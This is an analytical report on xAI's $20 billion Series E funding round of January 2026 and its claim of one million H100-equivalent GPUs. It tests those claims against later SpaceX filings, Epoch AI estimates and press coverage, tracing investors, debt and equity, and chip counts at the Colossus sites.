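# xAI's $20 billion funding round of January 2026 and its claim of one million H100 equivalents in Memphis

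## What xAI announced on 6 January 2026

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It develops Grok, a family of language models that people use mainly through a chatbot, and it owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. To train and run Grok, the company builds its own data centers in the Memphis area under the name Colossus.

On 6 January 2026 xAI (2026) announced that it had completed its Series E, a sale of preferred stock to investors, raising $20 billion against a target of $15 billion. Reviewing its progress in 2025, the company wrote that its data centers Colossus I and II had finished the year "with over one million H100 GPU equivalents". An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing capacity based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. A company's computing capacity limits how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve, so the figure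 was a claim about where xAI stood among its rivals.

Four weeks later, on 2 February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX then prepared to sell shares to the public and had to file audited accounts that include xAI's business, which outsiders can now use to check the January claims. Sources from mid-2026 call the business SpaceXAI, and in October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

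### A finished round and a unit of capacity

The round that closed in January had begun months before. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025), published on 8 October, reported that xAI was enlarging an existing round to $20 billion with help from Nvidia and others. Part of that financing was to buy Nvidia processors for Colossus 2. Some of the $20 billion may therefore have already paid for chips that xAI counted among its million H100 equivalents, in which case the full sum was not available to spend on additional chips.

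The million refers to H100 equivalents, a measure of computing performance. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centers, defines one H100 equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. By the end of 2025 xAI was using large numbers of chips from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation, so it could reach a million equivalents with far fewer than a million chips.

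Much of the coverage lost this distinction within hours. AFP's *Musk's xAI raises $20 bn in Nvidia-backed funding round* (2026) reported that the two sites "now house over one million high-performing GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip in question). eWeek's *Elon Musk's xAI Raises $20B in New Funding* compared the 100,000 GPUs with which Colossus opened in 2024 to "over one million advanced AI chips" and reported a tenfold expansion. Because the first 100,000 chips were H100s, xAI's claim does imply a tenfold rise in capacity, but not in the number of chips.

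Converge Digest's *xAI Raises $20B in Upsized Series E, Supported by NVIDIA, Cisco* (2026) contained a subtler version. It kept the word "equivalent" but applied it to "accelerators deployed by year-end", which presents a unit of measurement as a physical device and adds a claim about deployment that xAI had not made. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026) quoted the phrase correctly.

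xAI's own publicity may have prepared the ground for the mistake. On its page about Colossus, xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company advertises a "roadmap to 1M GPUs", meaning actual chips. Anyone who remembered that goal could easily have taken the January figure as news that xAI had reached it. The later filings settle the matter. In June 2026, five months after the announcement, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its share sale, described the two sites together as "consisting of hundreds of thousands GPUs".

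### Grok, X and the other claims

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, and by the time of the announcement it was selling the Grok 4 series. It took over X in March 2025. Musk controlled both companies and paid for one with shares in the other, as Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) reported. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, or $45 billion before subtracting X's debt. The Associated Press reporter Ortutay (2025), in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, pointed out that both companies were private and had no duty to disclose their finances. The combined company was still private in January 2026, so nobody outside it could compare the announcement with published accounts.

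xAI also reported about 600 million monthly active users "across the 𝕏 and Grok apps", a total that includes X's users because the two companies had merged. Most of these people used X, a social network much older than xAI, so the figure is a poor measure of how many used xAI's AI. The SpaceX prospectus gives a lower total of about 520 million for 31 December 2025. About 89 million of them, or roughly one in six, used Grok's AI features.

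The gap of 80 million probably reflects different definitions. SpaceX counts only registered users who were active in the previous 30 days, and it tries not to double-count people who use both services. xAI did not explain its method in January. Its total would be higher if it double-counted those people or included visitors without an account. Both numbers could be correct, but the one with a published definition is 13% lower. xAI also did not define its million H100 equivalents.

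xAI further wrote that Grok 5, its next major model, was "currently in training". This was still the position in June, when SpaceX listed Grok-5 among the models then training at Colossus 2. The model had still not appeared by 7 December 2026, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet whose title means "How strong can Grok 5 really be?". As of late 2025, xAI had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

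It is unclear whether "Grok 5" meant one particular model in January. Musk had said in November 2025 that it would have 6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In April 2026, according to 新智元, he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would be called Grok 5. The January sentence shows that xAI was using its chips for a large project, but not how many chips it was using.

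The rest of the review covered products: a voice agent that also runs in Tesla cars, an image and video generator, and Grok's integration with X. The review was a list of successes. AFP reported in the same story that Grok faced a growing international backlash for letting users make sexualized deepfakes of women and minors.

### What the chips do, and where they are

Engineers originally designed GPUs to draw images, which requires doing many simple calculations at the same time. Training a language model requires much the same. The system runs text through the model, measures how far the model's predictions were off, and changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. A single GPU would take far too long, and the largest models do not fit in its memory.

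Developers therefore connect thousands of GPUs into a cluster. Each GPU works on a share of the data or a part of the model, and they exchange results over a fast network during training. If all the GPUs can work together on one training run, the industry calls the cluster "coherent". This is why companies compete over the size of individual sites as well as their total number of chips. After training, the same hardware can run the model for users.

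Nvidia released the H100, part of its Hopper generation, in 2022. So many AI developers bought it that it became a convenient unit for comparing sites with different chips. A count of H100 equivalents is based on peak performance, the most a chip can do under ideal conditions, so a chip adds the same amount to the total whether it is busy, idle or waiting for a power connection.

Colossus 1 is in a former appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computing systems, describes four halls with 25,000 GPUs each. xAI brought this first cluster of about 100,000 H100s online in 122 days, according to the SpaceX prospectus. Epoch AI dates the milestone to 2 September 2024 and estimates that the site's capacity had doubled by February 2025. In September 2025, the chip and data center analysts Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) estimated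 in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* that the site had roughly 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. That is far short of a million H100 equivalents, so unless Colossus 1 grew sharply in the last months of 2025, most of the capacity xAI claimed had to be at the second site.

Colossus 2 was much newer. In March 2025 an xAI affiliate bought several parcels of land on Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis, for almost $80 million, according to property records that Lockwood cites. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relays an estimate that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, whereas other developers had taken around 15 months to build their own large clusters.

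Colossus 2 is only partly in Memphis. SpaceX uses the name for data centers there and in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that xAI placed gas turbines for the site on the Mississippi side. About a week before the funding news, Musk also announced that xAI had bought another building, which SiliconANGLE, citing The Information, described as a former warehouse outside Memphis. That building is very unlikely to have contributed to a total for the end of 2025, because xAI had only just bought it.

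It is harder to tell how much of Colossus 2 was working by then. The SpaceX prospectus says that the first cluster there, with about 110,000 Blackwell chips, took 91 days to bring online, and a second cluster of the same size took 64 days. Those durations alone don't show when the clusters started running, which xAI's claim depends on. If the second cluster started up in January or February 2026, xAI could not have used it on 31 December, even if every chip was already in the building.

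### What the announcement left out

The announcement runs to about a page, and a private company had no obligation to say more. Still, a reader who wanted to test its two main numbers would have needed several facts that xAI did not give:

- How much each investor paid. xAI named eight, among them Nvidia and Cisco's investment arm, and referred to others without naming them. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) could add only its own earlier report that Nvidia had planned to put in up to $2 billion.
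- How much of the $20 billion was debt. xAI's law firm called the whole sum equity in Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026), whereas Bloomberg had written in October of a mixture of equity and debt.
- How many chips xAI had, and of which types.
- How it converted them into H100 equivalents. A chip's speed depends on the number format in which it calculates, so the same chips can yield quite different totals.
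- Whether the chips were running. "Ending the year with" would fit chips at work on Grok 5, and it would also fit chips that xAI had installed but could not yet power.
- What the company was worth. News outlets supplied this themselves and did not agree: SiliconANGLE repeated a CNBC report from November that the round would value xAI at $230 billion, while eWeek wrote of a valuation "approaching $200 billion".

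The following sections take up these gaps in the same order, and compare the chips with xAI's spending before turning to the valuation.

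## Establishing who put in the $20 billion and on what terms

Almost all of the $20 billion that xAI announced was payment for new shares, and xAI had received about two-thirds of it before the end of 2025. Neither fact was public in January 2026. Over the preceding months, the press had reported several financings of similar size, one of them mostly debt, and Musk had denied three of the reports. Share records that SpaceX later filed make it possible to tell these financings apart.

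### Six months of reports and denials

On 11 July 2025, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* reported that xAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $200 billion. The company had recently raised $10 billion, half of it debt. Musk answered on X the same day: "xAI is not seeking funding right now. We have plenty of capital."

In September CNBC reported that xAI was raising $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation. Musk called this "fake news" and wrote that xAI was "not raising any capital right now", according to Wealth Professional's *Musk denies xAI's $10 billion fundraising claim*. But on 19 September, Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that xAI had already raised the money. It listed Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding, the investment company of the Saudi prince Al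 Waleed bin Talal, among the investors. xAI also wanted to borrow $3.5 billion to expand its data centers.

The $20 billion figure first appeared on 8 October. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia to invest in Musk’s xAI as part of US$20bil funding* (2025) reported about $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt. The money was to go through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion of the equity.

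On 13 November CNBC reported that xAI was raising $15 billion in a Series E, made up of the earlier $10 billion and another $5 billion. Musk called the report "false", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025), and xAI answered Reuters' questions with an apparently automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Five days later, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, presented investors with terms for $15 billion of new equity at a $230 billion valuation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Republic World's *Musk’s xAI In Advanced Talks To Raise $15 Billion* (2025). The Journal could not establish whether the $230 billion included the new money.

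In November Musk called the $15 billion figure false, but in January xAI gave the same amount as its original target. He may have been objecting to another detail, such as the valuation, and in September he may have been relying on the words "right now". But xAI was certainly selling shares during those months, and the anonymous sources described the round more accurately than Musk's posts did.

### Debt or equity

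Because xAI didn't say how much of the round was debt and how much was equity, some January coverage used the October figures. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Raises $20 Bn in Series E Round Backed*, for example, repeated the split of $7.5 billion in equity and $12.5 billion in debt. If that split had still applied, investors would have bought $7.5 billion of stock rather than $20 billion, and xAI's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, would have been wrong to call the round an "equity financing".

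The share records support the law firm's account. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June 2026, lists every series of preferred stock that xAI had created by the end of 2025. Series E shares cost $75.46 each, and xAI's charter allowed it to issue 265.0 million of them, for a total of $20.0 billion. xAI had therefore set up the Series E to raise the whole amount by selling shares. By 31 December, investors had already paid $13.5 billion for 179.2 million of these shares.

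The accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show another 78 million preferred shares, of an unnamed series, issued for $5.9 billion, or about $75 each. These were almost certainly Series E shares, because no earlier xAI series had cost more than $36.56 a share and SpaceX's own preferred stock did not grow during the quarter. xAI must have issued them by 2 February, when all its preferred stock converted into SpaceX stock.

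| Period | Series E shares | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 31 December 2025 | 179.2 million | $13.5 billion |
| 1 January to 2 February 2026 | about 78 million | $5.9 billion |
| Total issued by xAI | about 257 million | $19.4 billion |
| Maximum under the charter at the end of 2025 | 265.0 million | $20.0 billion |

This timing explains why the cash flow statement shows that SpaceX and its subsidiaries, including xAI, took in only $8.3 billion from selling stock in the first quarter of 2026, $7.4 billion more than a year earlier. Most of the money from January's $20 billion round had arrived in 2025. The $8.3 billion consists mainly of the last $5.9 billion of preferred stock and a later $2 billion from Tesla.

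SpaceX does not disclose when individual investors paid. The number of preferred shares did not change in the first quarter of 2025, so that year's sales took place between April and December. Press reports suggest they started no earlier than September. It is also unclear whether xAI had received all the money when it announced that the round was complete, because up to $5.9 billion may have arrived in the following four weeks.

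If the autumn reports referred to two separate sales, with $10 billion of stock sold at one valuation and then $15 billion at a higher one, the records would probably show two prices. They show only one, $75.46, so the $10 billion, $15 billion and $20 billion were more likely successive totals for a single sale, and adding them together would overstate the amount raised.

xAI did raise the debt reported in October, but separately from the $20 billion round. On 12 October an xAI subsidiary signed a lease for AI hardware with Valor. SpaceX recorded $4.5 billion of debt from that lease at the end of the year and another $5.4 billion from a second lease signed in January 2026. On 7 January, the day after xAI's announcement, the investment firm Apollo (2026) said it had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that was spending $5.4 billion on chips and other equipment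 to lease to xAI. A fund document from the asset manager State Street lists the remaining $1.9 billion as equity.

The $20 billion reported in October and the $20 billion raised in January were therefore probably separate financings. Bloomberg in October described equity and debt in the vehicle that would buy the chips, whereas the Series E consisted of shares in xAI itself. Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*, relaying a report by The Information, describes a second chip vehicle of about $5.3 billion as part of a larger financing programme run by Valor. Sullivan & Cromwell also advised xAI on the lease that Apollo announced, so the firm was well placed to tell the two apart.

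xAI's backers therefore supplied more than the headline figure. By 31 March 2026, the debt from the first two Valor leases stood at $9.0 billion, on top of the Series E. Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) had counted xAI among the companies using structures that can keep such borrowing off their balance sheets. This debt, however, is on SpaceX's balance sheet because the deals did not meet the accounting test for a genuine sale and lease.

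### What a Series E share gave its owner

Preferred stock is a form of ownership that ranks ahead of common stock when a company pays out money. The SpaceX prospectus sets out the terms for the Series E:

- **Dividends.** Holders were entitled to $3.77 per share each year, or 5% of the price, before common shareholders received anything. xAI owed this only if its board declared a dividend, and missed years did not accumulate. The board never declared one.
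- **Sale or liquidation.** Holders would receive either their purchase price plus any declared dividends, or what they would have got as common shareholders, whichever was greater.
- **Conversion.** Holders could exchange their shares for Class A common stock at any time. A sufficiently large public offering would convert the shares automatically.
- **Votes.** Each share carried one vote per share of common stock it could become. Series A shares, from xAI's first round, carried ten.

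The right to the purchase price worked as a floor. An investor with one million Series E shares had paid $75.46 million. If a buyer had taken over xAI at a price worth $40 per common share, the investor could have claimed the full $75.46 million, provided the buyer paid enough to cover what xAI owed all its preferred holders. At $100 per share, the investor would have taken the common shareholder's payout of $100 million instead.

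This makes the Series E safer than common stock, but unlike a loan, it carried no interest and no repayment date. SpaceX records the stock separately from ordinary shareholders' equity because a change of control could force xAI to pay out the holders, but "equity financing" is still a fair description.

Series E investors lost this floor on 2 February, when each of their shares became 0.1433 of a SpaceX Class A share, which is common stock and has no such protection. Those who had bought in January held their preferred shares for at most five weeks. Some xAI staff could instead take $75.46 per share in cash for their xAI stock, so the merger valued a Series E share at the price its buyer had paid.

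### The investors

Of the eight investors that xAI named, Valor Equity Partners had the closest ties to Musk. The Chicago firm managed about $55 billion at the end of 2025. Its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and in May 2026 Valor's funds held 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A stock. Valor also leased chips to xAI, whose subsidiaries paid it $885 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, added a paragraph to its report drawing attention to the company's significant related-party transactions, of which the Valor leases are the largest.

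Two of the named investors manage state money from the Gulf. The Qatar Investment Authority is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and MGX is a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi. Both bought xAI stock in the Series C of December 2024, as did Valor and Fidelity Management & Research, which runs Fidelity's mutual funds. Baron Capital, a New York fund manager, has held large stakes in Tesla and SpaceX for years. StepStone Group invests in private companies and funds for institutions such as pension funds. The amount each of these six firms invested has not been publicly reported.

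On 18 February 2026, HUMAIN (2026), an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, announced that it had put $3 billion into the Series E before SpaceX bought xAI. This is the largest amount that any investor has confirmed, and about 15% of the money xAI raised from the shares. xAI's January announcement did not name HUMAIN and referred to unlisted investors only as "other key partners".

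xAI called Nvidia and Cisco Investments strategic investors, a term for companies that invest in a firm they also do business with. Nvidia makes xAI's GPUs, and Cisco sells networking equipment, which data centers need to connect their chips. There is no reported amount for Cisco. For Nvidia there is only Bloomberg's figure of up to $2 billion, which dates from October, when the plan centered on the chip vehicle.

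Nvidia invested in both deals. xAI listed it as a Series E investor, and Apollo called it an "anchor" limited partner in Valor's chip fund, meaning a lead investor with no role in running the fund. The $2 billion could have gone into either deal or been split between them. Nvidia's stake in the fund must be below $1.9 billion, since that was the fund's entire equity and other Valor clients contributed to it.

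Even if Nvidia put the full $2 billion into the Series E, it and HUMAIN together contributed $5 billion of the $19.4 billion. Investors whose individual contributions remain unknown put in at least $14 billion.

### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla, which Musk runs, agreed on 16 January to buy about $2 billion of Series E stock, ten days after xAI declared the round complete. It told its shareholders on 28 January. In the disclosure, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026), Tesla said the purchase was part of xAI's recently announced round and was on the same market terms as other investors.

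Tesla's investment was contentious because Musk ran both Tesla and xAI. Tesla shareholders were already suing him, arguing that he had breached his duty to Tesla by founding xAI as a separate company. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, more shares backed a Tesla investment in xAI than opposed it, but Tesla's rules treat abstentions as votes against. Storyboard18's *Tesla to invest $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI* cites this ambiguous result as evidence of shareholder opposition.

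Another of Musk's companies, SpaceX, financed xAI before Tesla did. It held about 55 million shares from xAI's previous round, the Series D, which would have cost about $2 billion at the issue price of $36.56.

Tesla's $2 billion purchase of xAI Series E stock needed regulatory approval, and neither the money nor the shares could change hands until the waiting period ended. SpaceX bought xAI before then, so Tesla never owned xAI stock, and its right to Series E shares became a right to SpaceX shares. On 12 March SpaceX issued Tesla 3.8 million Class A shares. That matches the merger terms of 0.1433 SpaceX shares per xAI share, since $2 billion would have bought 26.5 million Series E shares.

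After a five-for-one stock split in May, Tesla held 18,990,195 shares, less than 1% of SpaceX. They were worth about $2.6 billion at the $135 per share that SpaceX expected to charge in its public offering.

Tesla agreed to buy Series E stock at the Series E price, so it legally joined the round, but most of its money was probably not part of the announced $20 billion. Other investors had paid $19.4 billion by 2 February, which leaves only about $0.6 billion for Tesla. xAI also had only about 8 million shares left under the year-end limit, while Tesla was due 26.5 million. With Tesla included, the Series E raised about $21.4 billion. xAI may have known Tesla was coming and rounded that figure down, but it had little reason to do so when it was announcing how far it had exceeded its target.

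### Nvidia's money and Nvidia's chips

Unlike Fidelity or Qatar, Nvidia is also a supplier to xAI. If Nvidia pays $2 billion for xAI stock and xAI spends it on Nvidia chips, the cash returns to Nvidia as revenue and Nvidia keeps the stock. Its sales then look stronger than they would if it sold only to customers with their own money. Other investors may take those sales as proof of demand and pay more for AI companies, including xAI. If xAI later failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal* noted in October that Nvidia was central to both the funding and the chip supply.

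The usual defence is that the supplier's share is too small to drive the orders, and this is true of the Series E. Nvidia contributed at most $2 billion of the $19.4 billion, or about 10%. SpaceX's AI segment, which consists of xAI and X, had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025. If xAI had spent all of Nvidia's money on Nvidia chips, that would have covered less than a sixth of that year's spending, so xAI could have bought most of its chips without Nvidia's investment.

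The objection is stronger for Valor's chip fund, which exists to buy hardware that xAI will use, including Nvidia's GB200 systems. Nvidia's money could make up as much as 35% of the $5.4 billion, although the real share is lower because other investors supplied part of the equity. If Nvidia put the highest possible amount into both deals, it would have provided $3.9 billion of the $24.8 billion total, or about 16%. The true share is probably well below that, because the reports mention only one planned investment of up to $2 billion.

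Nvidia's defenders can also say that the demand for the chips is real. Most of the money did come from investors who do not sell chips and would gain nothing from inflated orders. But xAI's customers paid for only a small part of the hardware. In 2025 the AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, which included X's advertising. xAI's orders therefore depended on investors' willingness to keep funding losses, and would have done so even if Nvidia had not invested.

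Better evidence of demand came in May 2026, when Anthropic, a rival AI developer, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for a monthly fee until May 2029. Anthropic had no stake in making xAI's purchases look sensible. But either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the deal does not guarantee that the chips will earn back their cost.

Capacity's *Elon Musk doubles down on himself* (2026) made the same complaint about Tesla's investment, calling it "a circular deal". xAI does buy from Tesla, mainly Megapacks, the large batteries that steady the power supply at its data centers. SpaceX lists $191 million of xAI purchases from Tesla in 2024, $506 million in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026. These add up to $1.0 billion, half of what Tesla invested.

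Tesla's investment was much larger than Nvidia's relative to xAI's orders from each company, and it could have paid for all of xAI's purchases from Tesla twice. But xAI had bought almost $700 million of goods and services from Tesla before Tesla agreed to invest, so the investment cannot explain those orders. The only large purchase known to have followed Tesla's payment is $269 million of Megapacks in April 2026. The more serious concern is Musk's conflict of interest, since he led Tesla and controlled xAI.

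xAI also used its stock to attract business of its own. It issued warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, to customers at a price of a tenth of a cent per share. The customers earned these rights in proportion to what they paid xAI under a related agreement, so the warrants amounted to a discount paid in stock. Some of xAI's revenue therefore came from customers who were receiving part of their money's worth as shares in the company.

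Nvidia has since extended its role in financing its customers. In 2026 it formed partnerships with six financial institutions to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure that uses its products, according to *Apollo Partners with NVIDIA to Establish AI Compute Infrastructure Financing Platform*, an announcement by Apollo's law firm, Paul, Weiss. The money is to come from third parties, so less of Nvidia's own cash would return to it as sales, and its revenue would depend more on lenders' willingness to finance the companies that buy its chips.

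## Converting xAI's chips to H100 equivalents and counting them

At the end of 2025, xAI was running about 340,000 GPUs at its two Memphis-area sites. By Epoch AI's conversion method, that is about 554,000 H100 equivalents, a little over half of the "over one million" that xAI announced. The two sites did not pass one million until sometime between April and June 2026. These figures do not prove the announcement false, because xAI published no method, and the total depends heavily on the speed assigned to the newer chips and on whether chips that are not running count.

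### The formula

The conversion works one chip type at a time. Multiply the number of chips by the speed of one chip, divide by the speed of one H100, and add up the results for all types:

H100 equivalents = Σ (number of chips × speed of one chip ÷ speed of one H100)

A site with 10,000 H100s and 10,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast has 10,000 + 25,000 = 35,000 H100 equivalents, although it holds only 20,000 chips.

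A GPU has a different speed for each number format, so anyone publishing a total in H100 equivalents has to choose a format. Halving the number of bits makes numbers less precise but roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 8-bit speed because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs calculate in 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8).

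Nvidia's data sheets normally list a chip's speed with sparsity, which lets the chip skip part of the work when a model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. Most users get half the listed speed. Epoch AI therefore halves the H100's listed FP8 speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second and uses the result, 1,979 trillion, as the divisor when converting to H100 equivalents.

The ratios for xAI's other chips can be calculated from Epoch AI's figures for the two sites. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's capacity in June 2026 at 2.20 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second. Dividing this by the 440,000 Blackwell GPUs that SpaceX's filings describe gives 5,000 trillion operations per second per GPU.

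| Chip | FP8 speed without sparsity (trillion operations per second) | H100 equivalents per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | about 5,000 | 2.53 |
| GB300 (one GPU) | about 5,000 | 2.53 |

The H200 counts for no more than the H100 because it is the same processor with more memory. The GB300 improves on the GB200 in memory and FP4 speed, which do not affect a count based on FP8 speed.

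"GB200" is also ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name for a "superchip" that contains two GPUs, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 110,000 or 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs. The SpaceX prospectus supports that reading for Colossus 2, since it gives a figure of about 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 "processors", or 1.9 kilowatts each. That is about right for one Blackwell GPU with its share of a server and much too little for two.

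### What the unit leaves out

An H100 equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed, and its most obvious omission is memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141, so a developer can fit a given model onto fewer H200s, yet each chip counts as one H100 equivalent. Memory speed also limits how quickly a chip can generate text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text.

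Performance also depends on the connections between chips. An H100 server links eight GPUs directly, whereas a GB200 rack links 72, which lets them exchange results much faster. On jobs that require constant communication, a GB200 can therefore outperform an H100 by more than 2.53 to 1. Using that ratio understates Blackwell in such cases, which is one legitimate reason a company might prefer a higher one.

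xAI has published memory and network figures for Colossus 1, but they are hard to use. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* lists 170 petabytes per second of total memory bandwidth for 180,000 H100s. That is less than 1 terabyte per second for each GPU, although Nvidia rates the H100 model used in such servers at more than 3. Either the figure is out of date or xAI measured something else.

Finally, chips in use run well below their peak speed. They sit idle until data arrives, other chips finish or engineers restart failed jobs, and even well-run training jobs typically reach less than half of the theoretical peak. At 40% of peak, for example, the 276,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1 would do as much work as about 110,000 H100s at full speed.

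A mixture of chips can lower the share further. Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and around 30,000 GB200s, according to Saleem's *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*. When different chips share one training job, each step ends only when the slowest chip has finished, so the faster ones sit idle unless engineers divide the work very carefully. The formula adds the chips' speeds together without accounting for this idle time. This doesn't contradict xAI's claim, which was about capacity, but a million equivalents counted this way would not have given xAI a million H100s' worth of training.

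### The chips at Colossus 1

The chip count for Colossus 1 comes mainly from Musk. On 2 September 2024 he posted that the first 100,000 H100s were online and that the site would grow to 200,000 GPUs, including 50,000 H200s, "in a few months" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the expansion's completion to 17 February 2025, when xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs.

The last addition came in July 2025. Musk wrote that 230,000 GPUs, "including 30k GB200s", were training Grok at Colossus 1, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. Subtracting the GB200s leaves 200,000 Hopper chips, which matches the earlier plan of 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. State of AI's *Compute Index*, a public tally of large GPU clusters, lists the same split.

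Several of these sources probably repeat one another. Epoch AI cites Musk's breakdown, and the Compute Index may rely on it too. SemiAnalysis's matching estimate from September 2025 is stronger evidence because the firm tracks data centers itself, but it also had access to Musk's post.

The best outside check came from Anthropic, which said Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 GPUs when it agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site. Anthropic was going to pay for the chips, so it had good reason to know how many there were. Its figure also makes it unlikely that Musk's 30,000 GB200s were superchips, because the site would then have held 260,000 GPUs and "over 220,000" would have been an odd description.

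xAI's own page is less consistent. It gives the cluster as 200,000 GPUs in one place and 180,000 in another, and calls all of them H100s. The disagreement makes little difference here. With 180,000 Hopper chips instead of 200,000, Colossus 1 would have about 256,000 equivalents rather than 276,000.

It is a little less certain that all of the chips were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers its estimate to 209,000 equivalents for September and October, when xAI was replacing part of the site's cooling equipment. It restores the full 276,000 from 7 November, mainly because a new substation was due to start supplying power that fall. In a satellite image from February 2026, the substation appears complete and connected. The full figure is therefore more likely for 31 December, but the site could still have been at the lower level.

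### Three stages at Colossus 2

SpaceX's prospectus is a better source on Colossus 2 than Musk's posts, because companies face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. SpaceX describes three stages of construction. The first was a cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, and the second was a cluster of 110,000 GB300s. The third, which SpaceX still described as an expectation in June 2026, was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s.

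To find the starting dates, which SpaceX does not give, Epoch AI matched each stage to satellite images of the site:

- **First cluster.** On 8 September 2025 the gas turbines that were to power the site were not fully connected. By 19 October they were, and the battery facility looked complete. Epoch AI concludes that the first cluster was online by then.
- **Second cluster.** On 13 January 2026 a new set of cooling units was almost complete. By 6 April it was operating, and Epoch AI counts the cluster from that date.
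- **Third stage.** By 15 June 2026 the site had enough cooling and power for at least 220,000 further GPUs. An older table from Epoch AI had expected this for 1 July.

These are the dates of photographs, so each cluster may have started weeks before the image that first supports it.

The prospectus is consistent with the second cluster starting before New Year. SpaceX needed 64 days to bring it online. If those days began as soon as the first cluster was running, the second would have been ready between 11 November and 22 December 2025, in time for xAI's year-end count. If they began later, for instance when the GB300s arrived, the second cluster could have started as late as early April.

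The January photograph supports the later date, since xAI was unlikely to be running 110,000 additional GPUs before it had finished their cooling. But the photograph also shows other cooling units that xAI had installed since October, which could have served part of the cluster. The second cluster was most likely in the building on 31 December and either off or only partly running.

### The total at the end of 2025

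Counting only the chips that were probably running gives this result:

| Chips | Number | Equivalents per GPU | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Colossus 1 | 150,000 | 1.00 | 150,000 |
| H200, Colossus 1 | 50,000 | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| GB200, Colossus 1 | 30,000 | 2.53 | 76,000 |
| GB200, Colossus 2 | 110,000 | 2.53 | 278,000 |
| **Total** | **340,000** | | **554,000** |

Epoch AI's estimates for January 2026 also add up to 554,000, but Epoch AI took the chip numbers from the same filing and posts by Musk, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent count would be. Epoch AI did independently work out the dates, and it found that the cooling equipment in the photographs is consistent with the number of chips SpaceX reported.

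On Epoch AI's timeline, xAI reached a million about half a year after the date it had claimed:

| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 0 | 276,000 |
| 19 October 2025 | 209,000 | 278,000 | 487,000 |
| 7 November 2025 | 276,000 | 278,000 | 554,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | 276,000 | 278,000 | 554,000 |
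| 6 April 2026 | 276,000 | 556,000 | 832,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,388,000 |

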